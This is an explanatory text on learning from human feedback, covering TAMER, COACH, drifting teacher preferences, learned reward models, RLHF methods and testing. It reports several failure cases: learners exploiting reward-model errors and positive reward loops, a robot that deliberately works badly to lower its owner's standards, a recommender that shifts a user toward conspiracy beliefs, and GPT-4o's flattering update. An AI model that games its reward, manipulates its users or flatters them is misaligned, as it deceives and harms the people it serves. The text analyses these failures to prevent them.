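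Once the robot steers wide every time, the advantage of doing so is 0. Unlike in unlearning through silence, the teacher is watching and the 0 is an accurate judgment, but the estimate for steering wide still falls by a fifth on each visit. After four visits it is 0.82, below the outdated 0.85 for squeezing, so the robot squeezes past, earns −1 and goes back to steering wide. It relapses again after three more visits, and a third time after another four. The third −1 pushes the estimate for squeezing below 0, which ends the relapses. If the teacher had left after the first success, nobody would have corrected these relapses.

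The moving baseline causes this problem. If the teacher always compared the robot with one fixed policy, the feedback for a move from s to s′ would be

A(s,a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward that defines the task in the teacher's mind. The last two terms are a potential-based shaping reward, with V as the potential, so they would not change which behaviour is best for a learner with the same γ. But V rises as the robot improves, so the robot's estimates mix feedback from several baselines.

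Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a potential can change during training without changing which behaviour is best, as long as the program subtracts the same potential on leaving a state that it added on arriving there, so that the terms cancel. A teacher who revises their opinion between two moves breaks this condition.

Bahrpeyma's review compares twelve families of methods in which rewards or guidance change. Human feedback is the family in which an outside trainer causes the change. The review found no general result relating the speed of such changes to the learner's stability. It also does not settle whether other methods become unstable because they treat advantage-like signals as rewards.

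### How COACH uses the advantage

COACH avoids the problem by never storing the feedback as a value. In its simplest form, it keeps a preference θ(s,a) for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e raised to their preferences. After feedback f on action a, it updates the preferences:

θ ← θ + αf∇π(s,a)/π(s,a)

The gradient ∇π(s,a) is the direction that raises the action's probability fastest. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for the learner updating rarer actions less often. The preference for the chosen action rises by αf(1 − π(s,a)), and the preference for every other action b falls by αfπ(s,b).

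For example, with two equally likely actions and α = 1, one "good" (f = 1) raises the chosen action's probability from 50 to 73 per cent. If the probability is already 90 per cent, the same feedback raises it only to 92. Feedback of 0 changes nothing, so the learner keeps an action it has mastered.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve, if the average feedback satisfies

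E[f] = Q(s,a) − v(s)

Here Q is the value under the learner's current policy, and v(s) can be any quantity that depends on the state but not on the action. If v(s) = V(s), the feedback is the advantage.

This condition allows a teacher to be generous or strict, or to misjudge how good the learner usually is, as long as they shift their feedback equally for every action in a state. Such a shift has no effect on average because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. The people who averaged −18.3 for unchanged behaviour could still train a COACH learner if they were equally strict about the alternatives.

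The teacher needs to judge correctly how much better one action is than another, and this depends on what the learner will do next. A teacher who wrongly believes that a robot can handle a tight corner may praise a move that leads straight into it. To give exact advantages, the teacher would have to inspect the learner's policy.

The proof also doesn't cover the version that MacGlashan and colleagues used on the TurtleBot. To make the robot learn faster, they changed the action preferences directly instead of following the gradient of the policy. A constant bonus no longer cancels under that rule, because the most frequent action receives it most often.

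### What teachers can see of the learner

Teachers have to infer a robot's policy from its behaviour. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) examines how well this works. It selects 20 studies of people teaching robots from a list of 195 papers, and classifies each by how often the robot updated its knowledge and how often it seemed to the teacher to be learning.

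In some of these studies, scripted movements and gaze made the robots appear to learn when they did not. Their teachers still adapted, for example by exaggerating their demonstrations or changing the timing. Teachers could also miss real learning, because a robot that updates after every step may look unchanged until the difference is large enough to see. None of the 20 studies used a robot that learned only continuously, although some combined continuous learning with occasional feedback from the teacher.

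When feedback depends on the policy, a teacher who mistakenly believes the robot has improved may raise their standards too early, and a value learner then records lower rewards for behaviour that hasn't changed. COACH can tolerate this shift on average if it applies to every action in the state.

Signs of progress can also affect how much people teach. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) followed participants through five rounds of positive feedback from the robot. Among participants whose feedback took their intentions into account, the share who increased their teaching fell from 54 per cent after the first round to 29 per cent after the fifth. Among those whose feedback was based only on performance, it fell from 47 to 27 per cent.

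### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared Q-learning, TAMER and COACH on an 8 × 5 grid with simulated teachers. The goal was seven cells to the right of the start, and the six cells between them carried a penalty of 1. The shortest safe route took nine moves.

One teacher gave only the task's reward, +5 at the goal and −1 in the penalty cells. Another also gave +1 for each move that matched the best policy. A third calculated the exact advantage of each move from the learner's current policy. The researchers ran every combination 99 times and stopped any episode that reached 1,000 steps.

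| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Learned well | Could fail | Did poorly without traces |
| +1 for each correct move | Did poorly | Did best | Did well |
| Advantage | Did poorly for most of training | Did very badly at first, then had a good median | Did best |

Each learner did best with the feedback it was designed for. When each correct move earned +1, Q-learning ran into a positive circuit. With a discount factor of 0.99, stepping forward and back forever was worth about 50, while walking to the goal was worth less than 15. COACH did poorly with the task reward because λ was set to 0, so earlier moves got no credit for the reward at the goal. With λ = 0.9 it learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning.

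Under advantage feedback, TAMER's median number of steps was close to COACH's after about ten episodes, but 29 per cent of TAMER's runs never improved and hit the limit in all 100 episodes. The median did not reflect these failures because it can stay low until half the runs fail. The mean would have shown them, since those runs alone add at least 290 steps to it. Q-learning still did poorly after 100 episodes in 14 per cent of runs.

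This comparison is weak evidence of how often the full version of TAMER would fail. It used a simplified version that adds α times the feedback to the current prediction, without first subtracting that prediction from the feedback. Repeated praise therefore raises the prediction without limit, whereas in the full version the prediction settles near the average feedback. The simulated teacher also knew the learner's exact policy, so COACH received better advantage feedback than a person could give.

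### Where COACH can go wrong

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that designers don't know in advance which kind of feedback a teacher will give. They analysed COACH with feedback given as one-step rewards, as advantages, and as labels that are 1 for the correct action and 0 otherwise.

COACH has no discount factor γ, and Shah and colleagues argue that it therefore behaves as if γ were 1. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Going left is better only if 4 + 10γ > 10, so γ must be above 0.6, but COACH would go left even if the task's γ were 0.3. They conclude that COACH converges to a suboptimal policy under one-step rewards and under correctness labels. They accept the original argument that it should converge under advantage feedback,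 although their abstract lists advantage feedback among the cases where COACH can behave suboptimally.

Their variant, E-COACH, starts a new trace in each episode, never fades it, and multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began:

e ← e + ∇π(s,a)/π(s,a)

θ ← θ + αγᵗfe

Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH's average update over an episode matches that of REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a policy using the return after each action. Under all three kinds of feedback, E-COACH therefore converges to a local optimum or to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some changes would still improve the policy. The proof also covers advantages because later advantages average to 0 under the current policy, so they add only noise to the credit for earlier actions.

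The guarantee has practical drawbacks. With γ = 0.9, feedback given 20 steps into an episode counts for only 12 per cent as much as feedback at the start. The trace never fades, so each press changes the preferences for every earlier action in the episode, which makes learning noisier.

The proof for correctness labels also assumes that praise for perfect behaviour continues forever, giving it a value of 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯. If the task ends at the goal, the praise ends there too, and E-COACH could learn to pace like the corridor robot.

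In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER had difficulty with one-step rewards and with advantages. Q-learning's success with advantages contrasts with the earlier results. Shah and colleagues ran each learner only ten times, so chance could explain part of the difference. A learner that fails in 14 per cent of runs would still succeed in all ten 22 per cent of the time.

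The shaping formula suggests another explanation. Once Q-learning's policy stops changing, the teacher's baseline stops moving too, and further feedback indicates the best behaviour. The learner's success then depends on its policy and its estimates settling together. Shah and colleagues suggest that carefully reducing the step size might achieve this, but left the question open.

### When the teacher wants something new

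Rising standards leave the ranking of actions unchanged, but a new goal can reverse it. For example, an owner who wanted a fast cleaning robot may want a slow one after getting a puppy.

A constant step size gradually reduces the weight of old presses, halving it about every 3 visits at α = 0.2, but time alone does not reduce it. If the owner punished slow driving in January but wants it in June, a robot that has not driven slowly since January still has its January estimate.

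**Recency weighting** can instead discount old evidence by its age, including evidence about moves the robot no longer makes. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. With a weighting factor of 0.9, a choice made ten time steps ago counts 35 per cent as much as a current one, and with 0.7 it counts 3 per cent as much. In simulations with drifting preferences, the weighted method did better than ordinary DPO. *Controllable AI* (2026) summarises work in which the loss from drift was bounded under this kind of weighting, while standard DPO degraded.

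A sliding window discards all evidence older than a set age. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) uses one for web agents whose environment changes, and adds an exploration bonus based on recent visits. A similar bonus could prompt the cleaning robot to try driving slowly again, since it would have no recent evidence about that behaviour. But a window discards useful evidence when nothing has changed, and with sparse feedback it may contain very few presses.

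**Change detection** keeps old evidence until new feedback contradicts it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if preferences switch at most K times, a learner that updates after its first error following each switch makes mistakes that grow at most in proportion to K. A learner that never uses feedback after acting can make mistakes in proportion to the length of training. The proof assumes that feedback on a mistake reveals the right action. A "bad" button reveals it when there are only two options, but with four options, any of the other three could be right.

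*PEARL* (2026) uses prediction errors to determine what to forget when only some of a system's users change their minds. In one test, the preferences of 75 per cent of users changed rapidly for three rounds of training and then stayed fixed. Every method's reward dropped sharply during the change, but by the tenth round PEARL's reward was 3.6 points higher than a greedy learner's. The paper doesn't test preferences that keep changing at a constant rate, which it describes as unrealistic.

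Slips make changes harder to detect. Suppose the teacher hits the wrong button one time in five, and before each visit there is a 1 per cent chance that they have switched between wanting fast and slow driving. If b is the robot's probability that they still want fast driving, it first allows for a switch:

b ← 0.99b + 0.01(1 − b)

It then applies Bayes' rule to the press. If the robot starts out certain that the teacher wants it to drive fast and receives "bad" for doing so four times in a row, the probability it assigns to that goal falls to 96, 83, 54 and finally 23 per cent. If the teacher still wants fast driving, four mistaken presses in a row would cause the same drop about once every 780 visits. A learner that assumes the goal is permanent and has counted 20 more "good" presses than "bad" ones would need 20 "bad" presses to reach even odds.

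A change detector can also mistake rising standards for a new goal. Once the vase robot learns to steer wide of the vase, its teacher starts punishing it for squeezing past, which used to earn praise. If the program reacts by erasing its estimates, it loses a ranking of actions that was still correct. It should first check whether the teacher now ranks the actions differently or has only lowered the feedback for all of them.

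**A hidden teacher state** lets the program use the same calculation without erasing its old estimates. The program treats the teacher's current goal as part of the state, keeps separate value estimates for each possible goal, and chooses actions according to how probable each goal is. If the owner wants slow driving only when the puppy is visiting, the robot can return to its old estimates afterwards instead of relearning them. The designer has to specify the possible goals or have the program learn them, and each set of estimates gets only part of the feedback.

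*BECON* (2026) gives a learner this kind of belief about drifting preferences and tests it on simulated robots with several objectives. No single rate of drift gave the best results for every robot and measure. Moderate to fast drift could help the learner learn to infer the current preferences, but too much could slow its adaptation after a change.

Some changes follow a schedule, such as when a teacher gets tired toward the end of each session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies systems that decide when to hand a case to a human expert whose accuracy changes over time. Most of the improvement came from the pattern the system had learned in training. Live feedback on whether the expert was right added a small but consistent gain, even when it arrived up to ten steps late, and was more useful when the expert's accuracy dipped unexpectedly. A robot could similarly learn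 when its teacher's feedback usually becomes unreliable and use recent presses mainly to detect exceptions.

### Teachers whom the learner changes

All these methods try to follow the teacher's changes, but the learner may cause some of them. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) simulates a teacher whose rule changes partly because the teacher disagrees with the learner. This feedback loop adds to any drift from outside causes.

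A learner that maximises future praise can benefit from changing its teacher's standards. Suppose a demanding owner gives a cleaning robot 0.5 per step for good work. If the robot works badly for five steps, receiving −1 for each, the owner lowers their standards and gives 0.8 per step from then on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, working well throughout is worth 5 and working badly first is worth 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the values are 50 and about 71, so the robot does better by working badly first.

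Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a formal model of this problem. They give the person a cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge the program, such as preferences, beliefs or emotions. (This θ is unrelated to COACH's preferences.) Each action can change both the ordinary state and the person:

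T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on θ, the person's current preferences, so the same event can have a different value after the person changes. For example, suppose a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first recommendation gets a reward of −100 because Bob objects to it, but he then becomes a believer and each later one gets 100. If the system plans at least three steps ahead and adds up the rewards Bob gives at each moment, its best strategy is to influence him.

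Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the best average reward per step is higher in the second state than in the first, a learner with a long enough horizon will always cause the person to change states.

A short horizon removes only some of these incentives. Clickbait can earn more engagement immediately and then damage the user's trust, so a system that looks only one step ahead keeps using it, even though looking further ahead would lead it to stop. TAMER, with γ = 0, would not take five steps to lower its owner's standards, but it could still choose an action that brings immediate praise and makes the owner a worse judge later.

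Knowing the person's current state would not settle whose judgment should count. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. They compared eight possible objectives:

| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Can reward the program for changing the person |
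| The person at the end | Ignores any objections they had before they changed |
| The person at the start | Can lock in their early wishes |
| The person as they would have become without the program | Gives up on helping them improve their judgment further |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| The person now, with no planning ahead | Limits what the program can do and still allows some influence |
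| One version of the person chosen in advance | Requires someone to justify the choice |
| Every version, each of which must prefer the program to inaction | May also leave inaction as the only option |

They place TAMER in the first row, and the methods for tracking drift belong there too, because they follow the teacher's latest feedback however it changes. This is reasonable when the teacher's goals change for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as getting a new puppy. But if the robot caused the change, adapting faster also lets it benefit sooner from having done so.

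Using only the teacher's original judgment also causes a form of lock-in. If Bob believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep showing them to him, and if he later changed his mind, it would try to change it back. Carroll and colleagues note that collecting new feedback at regular intervals may not fix this, because a person the system has kept in the same state may ask for more of the same.

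## Putting a learned reward model between the teacher and the value estimates

A learner needs a steady supply of fresh feedback to keep up with a teacher's changing standards, and many learners need more practice than anyone could watch. Designers therefore often collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use the model to supply a reward on every step. The learner builds its value estimates from the model's predictions, and the teacher has to return only when the model needs more data.

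Unlike TAMER, such a learner sums the model's predicted rewards over time, so it can get stuck in any loop where the sum is large enough.

A reward model largely removes the problem of silence, as the running averages of Parisi and colleagues did. It reduces the effect of slips by pooling judgments of similar situations, but it reproduces the teacher's biases. It also makes its own errors, which the learner treats as reward.

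Because the learner seeks high rewards, it tends to find cases where the reward model overestimates the reward. Suppose ten unfamiliar moves should all receive a reward of 0, and the model's prediction for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the ten predictions will average about 0.77, and the learner will prefer that move.

### From button presses to comparisons

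Two papers from 2017 brought this design to neural networks. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images. A network pretrained on game images, without human feedback, compressed each state from 51,200 numbers to 100. The program also stored all the feedback and kept retraining on it, so each piece could improve the model many times. With 15 minutes of feedback, the agent bowled better than humans. Deep TAMER still chose the action with the highest predicted reward, so it had no long-run value estimates that could go wrong.

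Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to maximise the sum of the predicted rewards. Their teachers watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. The model treats the answer as a matter of probability:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over each clip. If they are 2 and 1, the model gives a 73 per cent probability that the teacher will choose the first clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers this to 71 per cent. The assumption also caps the probability at 95 per cent, so a single mistake by the teacher can't drive the model to extreme predictions.

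Comparisons avoid some of the problems with button feedback. The teacher judges recorded clips, so reaction time doesn't matter. The teacher's generosity doesn't matter either, because adding the same amount c to every step raises both sums equally and leaves the probability unchanged.

For the same reason, comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. A model that predicts 0.5 more for every step fits the answers equally well, but in a task that ends at the goal, the extra 0.5 could turn a harmless loop into a positive circuit. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predictions to average zero. They also removed the endings, because an ending gives the agent a hint about the task. A simulated robot that fell over received a penalty and carried on, and each Atari game ran as one continuous episode. Removing the endings also makes the choice of zero point harmless, as in any continuing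 task.

On a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The teachers judged less than 1 per cent of the agents' behaviour. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues also tested a version in which all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and played very long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, from early behaviour that the agent soon stopped producing. The reward model therefore needs new comparisons during training, but each update changes the reward that the value estimates are based on.

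### When the model changes, old rewards remain

Many learners keep a replay buffer, a record of past steps that they sample repeatedly to update their estimates. Each entry holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If the reward came from a reward model, the entry still holds the old prediction after the model changes.

Suppose a cleaning robot has two states, the hall and the kitchen. In the hall it can wait or go to the kitchen, and in the kitchen it stays and cleans. The discount factor is 0.9. The first reward model, fitted to a handful of judgments, predicts rewards of 0.5 for waiting, 0 for going and 0.2 for cleaning. Waiting for ever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Cleaning for ever is worth 2, so going to the kitchen is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The robot therefore waits.

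The teacher then compares a few clips of waiting and cleaning, and the retrained model predicts a reward of 1 for cleaning. Cleaning for ever is now worth 10 and going to the kitchen is worth 9, so the robot should go. But its value estimates don't change, because its buffer still holds 1,000 cleaning steps from early exploration, all stored with a reward of 0.2. New cleaning steps would be stored with a reward of 1, but the robot would need more than 800 of them before it valued going above waiting. It rarely cleans while it is waiting in the hall, so it keeps waiting.

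The program can fix the stored rewards by running the new model over the whole buffer. The value estimates then take longer to catch up. In each sweep below, the program recomputes every estimate from the relabelled rewards and the estimates of the previous sweep:

| | Clean | Go to the kitchen | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before relabelling | 2 | 1.8 | 5 |
| After 1 sweep | 2.8 | 1.8 | 5 |
| After 7 sweeps | 6.17 | 5.17 | 5 |
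| After many sweeps | 10 | 9 | 8.6 |

The robot changes its behaviour after the seventh sweep, without revisiting the kitchen. A SARSA(λ) learner keeps no buffer, so it has no old rewards to correct, but its value estimates are just as outdated. It can raise its estimate for cleaning only by going to the kitchen, and the low estimate makes it less likely to go there.

Retraining the reward model can make the value estimates outdated even if it doesn't change the teacher's apparent preferences. If the retrained model predicts 0.1 more for every step and γ is 0.99, the correct value of every action in a continuing task rises by 10. The correct ranking stays the same, but the learner raises its estimates first for the actions it updates most often, so it overrates them relative to the others. Rescaling the predictions, as Christiano and colleagues did, limits these shifts.

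### Keeping the estimates up to date

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) relabelled the entire buffer every time the reward model changed. Relabelling significantly improved the performance of a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 comparisons. The robots also explored on their own before receiving any feedback, with a bonus for reaching states unlike those they had already visited. This gave the teacher more varied clips to compare and further improved the results.

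Christiano and colleagues avoided stored rewards by using policy-gradient methods, which learn from recent behaviour and then discard it. These methods handle a changing reward better but need much more practice. On three simulated walking and running tasks, with a program as the teacher, PEBBLE needed 1,400 comparisons to match a learner that saw the true reward. A policy-gradient version of the earlier method fell short of its own benchmark even with up to 2,100 comparisons.

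Relabelling updates the stored rewards to match the current reward model, but that model may still lag behind the teacher's current preferences. If the teacher has changed their mind, the model also needs a way to give less weight to comparisons made before the change.

A designer can reset the value estimates to 0 after relabelling. In the example, the robot prefers the kitchen from the third sweep on instead of the seventh, because the old estimate of 5 for waiting is gone. But the reset also discards estimates that were still correct, and a robot that has to keep working while it relearns will behave badly at first. PEBBLE keeps its value network from one round of feedback to the next.

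Freezing the reward model between rounds gives the estimates time to settle. While the model is frozen, the reward depends only on the state and the action, which restores one of the conditions of the convergence theorems. But the learner also has more time to exploit the model's errors, as the Pong agent did. As a compromise, Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons less often as training went on, about halving the rate each time the number of steps doubled. The model then changes most at the start, when the learner has few good estimates to lose. For the Atari games, they also trained the model on clips of random play before the agent began to learn, which made it less likely that an untrained model would lead the agent into bad behaviour it couldn't recover from.

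Both papers also averaged the predictions of several reward models, usually three. In the example of ten worthless moves, averaging three models with independent errors would reduce the expected overestimate from 0.77 to 0.44. The real benefit is probably smaller, because models that learn from the same teacher share many of their errors.

### How many judgments, and when to ask for them

The number of judgments needed depends on the task and on how well the learner reuses its experience. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Lee and colleagues taught the same kind of robot a backflip with 50. They also used 200 comparisons to correct a walking robot that had learned to hop on one leg because the programmed reward allowed it. In all these cases the researchers gave the feedback themselves, so people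 who don't know how the learner works might need more.

A program can try to save effort by asking only the most informative questions, for example about pairs of clips on which several reward models disagree. Christiano and colleagues found that picking pairs this way made performance worse in some tasks than picking them at random. In PEBBLE, choosing uncertain pairs helped the four-legged robot but made no difference in two easier tasks.

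The value estimates can also determine when the learner asks for feedback. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes a method by Lou and others in which the learner asks only when it detects discrepancies in its Q-values.

SPARQ, which Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) present in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, asks when learning stalls. It sends a question if performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. After each question it has to wait before asking again, and it stops when it has used up its budget. The test was a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. The arm had a programmed reward, and an oracle that stood in for a human supervisor gave corrections on request:

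| When the arm asked | Success | Share of budget used | Return after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At every opportunity | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ matched constant help with half as many questions, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the simple task. The arm needed only the cube's two coordinates, and the programmed reward already indicated whether it was getting closer, so help was about equally useful at any time. They argue that SPARQ's steadier rate of questions would be less tiring for a person. The experiment is good evidence that this arm didn't need constant feedback, but it doesn't show that stalled progress is a good time to ask for help.

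The rule for when to ask the teacher also needs a measure of progress that doesn't come from the reward model. If the learner is exploiting an error in the model, the predicted reward keeps rising while the learner's behaviour gets worse, so a rule based on predicted reward wouldn't trigger a request for feedback.

Another way to get more out of each question is to choose clips that are easier to compare. To open a window, for example, a robot arm has to grasp the handle and then pull it. If one clip shows the arm reaching and the other shows it pulling, the teacher will probably prefer the second because it is closer to success, even if the pull is clumsy. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that people tended to prefer clips from later in this task. A preference for the later stage teaches the reward model little about how to reach or how to pull.

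STAIR therefore favours pairs of clips from the same stage. The program doesn't know the stages in advance, so it learns how easily the robot gets from one state to another under its current policy, and treats states that are close in this sense as belonging together. People who looked at the selected pairs judged them to be from the same stage more often than pairs selected by PEBBLE. With a program as the teacher, STAIR also learned to open a door from fewer comparisons:

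| Comparisons | Success with STAIR | Success with PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

This works because sorting actions within each stage takes fewer comparisons than sorting them all together. For a task with ten stages and five possible actions in each, sorting all 50 combinations from best to worst takes about 50 × log₂ 50 ≈ 282 comparisons, while sorting the five actions within each stage takes about 50 × log₂ 5 ≈ 116 in total. Luan and colleagues prove a similar advantage for tasks in which every action leads to the next stage.

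Where the learner can stay in a stage, a designer should keep some comparisons between stages. If the teacher only compares reaching with reaching and pulling with pulling, the answers don't show that pulling is closer to success. The reward model could then give a high reward to every step of the first stage, and a learner with a high discount factor might hover near the handle and never pull it. STAIR reduces this risk because it also gives weight to pairs on which its reward models disagree, so it can still select some pairs from different stages.

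### Language models with and without a critic

Developers of language models use the same design, except that people compare answers instead of clips. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method that early RLHF systems made popular, a second network called the critic predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. The reward includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which limits how far training can exploit the reward model's errors.

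PPO uses the critic to compute the advantage, which is the actual return minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 1.2 partway through an answer and the return is 2, the advantage of the next token is 0.8 and PPO makes that token more likely. The discount factor is normally 1, because the score is for the answer as a whole.

Several current methods have no critic, meaning no learned value function. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, GRPO subtracts the average of 1 from each score and divides by the standard deviation of 0.71, which gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Of the policy-gradient methods Lambert compares, only PPO needs a learned value function.

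This changes which problems carry over from value learning. In SARSA, an outdated estimate affects behaviour directly because the learner picks the action with the highest estimate. A critic doesn't pick the tokens, and if it overestimates the return from some point in an answer, it lowers the advantage of every possible next token by the same amount. On average this cancels out, as a strict teacher's baseline does in COACH. The cancellation is exact only if the program measures the return to the end of the answer. Many versions of PPO also use the critic's later predictions to compute the advantage, so its errors can affect what the model learns.

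Old rewards are less of a problem too, because these methods train on recently generated answers and keep no replay buffer. But a critic that learned to predict one reward model's scores will be wrong after the developer replaces that model. According to Lambert, the established practice is to start the critic as a copy of the reward model. A developer who does this in each round gets a critic that matches the new rewards from the start.

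Positive circuits can't arise in the same way when each answer gets one score, because there is no second reward to go back for. The reward model's errors matter as much as ever, and GRPO can magnify them. If the four answers score 1.01, 1, 1 and 0.99, their advantages are again 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, even if the differences are only noise in the reward model. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in score have small effects.

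### Learning from users' ratings

The judgments in RLHF usually come from people paid to compare answers. Companies also have ratings from ordinary users, which are closer to the sparse and selective presses of a household teacher. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a heart emoji, called a "Love" reaction. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages received one.

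Han and colleagues labelled a message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, so a missing heart counted as a negative example. Users often sent hearts to end a conversation warmly, but rarely sent one when the chatbot refused a request. The reward model therefore scored some refusals low even when refusing was correct. Filtering the data barely helped, so they relied on separate reward models for safety and helpfulness to offset the effect.

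Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not trained on hearts, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users sent hearts. Han and colleagues then trained on the score with different weights and tested the results on users. A weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 per cent. The chatbot's tone also became bubblier, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell, with helpfulness falling more at the higher weight. When training optimised too hard for hearts, the model learned to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because goodbyes get hearts.

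Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used ratings more cautiously for the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found users' signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so their main reward model learned from trained annotators' comparisons. Models that predicted user behaviour, such as a thumbs-up or a reply within ten minutes, ended up with a smaller role, helping to select good answers for the chat model to imitate. Nie and colleagues consider it an open question how to use such signals in reinforcement learning itself. Rewarding replies would also bring back an incentive to prolong the episode, this time by keeping the user talking.

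They freeze the reward models within each round. After every release, they collect new conversations, retrain the reward models for the next round, and rebuild the set of selected answers from recent traffic, which has much the same effect as relabelling a buffer. Seven of the eight versions they released this way increased how much people used the characters in week-long tests.

The best-known failure involving users' ratings came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI initially assessed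 that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If training adds the thumbs-up score to the main signal with a weight of 0.5, the honest answer wins by 1.10 to 1.05. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.12. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse which answer the training favours, even when neither reward model changes.

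The checks before the release didn't prevent it. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it, but none of the evaluations measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs-up ratings, so the test had the same weakness as the training.

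In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users later regret, but Carroll and colleagues showed that a longer horizon can also reward a system for changing what its users want.

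## Testing the learner with simulated and live teachers

A sound test of a learner needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the teacher. Judging the learner by the praise it collects repeats OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o. The test also needs enough repeated training runs to catch occasional failures. Few people would sit through that many sessions, so most runs need a simulated teacher, a program that gives feedback in a person's place. Real people take part at the start, to show what the program should imitate, and at the end, to check the result.

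### What to record in every run

A results table needs separate columns for task success and reward collected. Ranking by reward alone would have put Knox and Stone's circling mountain cars above the ones that did the task better.

Results should include the share of failed runs alongside the median. When MacGlashan and colleagues gave TAMER advantage feedback, its median result looked good even though 29 per cent of runs never improved.

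The designer should also pick perhaps twenty probe states before training, including a few off the usual route. After each episode, the designer should save the estimates for every action in those states. The most useful figure is the gap between the estimate for the wanted action and the highest estimate among the other actions, because this gap shrinks before the behaviour changes. An average over the states the learner visits is less useful because it shifts whenever the learner changes its route.

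The number of runs depends on how rare a failure the designer wants to catch. If a share p of runs fail, the chance that n runs include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 5 per cent of runs, n must satisfy

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

so the test needs 59 runs. Smaller tests miss a lot:

| Runs | Chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 5% of runs | Failure rate that could still be true if no run fails |
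|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | up to 45% |
| 8 | 34% | up to 31% |
| 10 | 40% | up to 26% |
| 30 | 79% | up to 10% |
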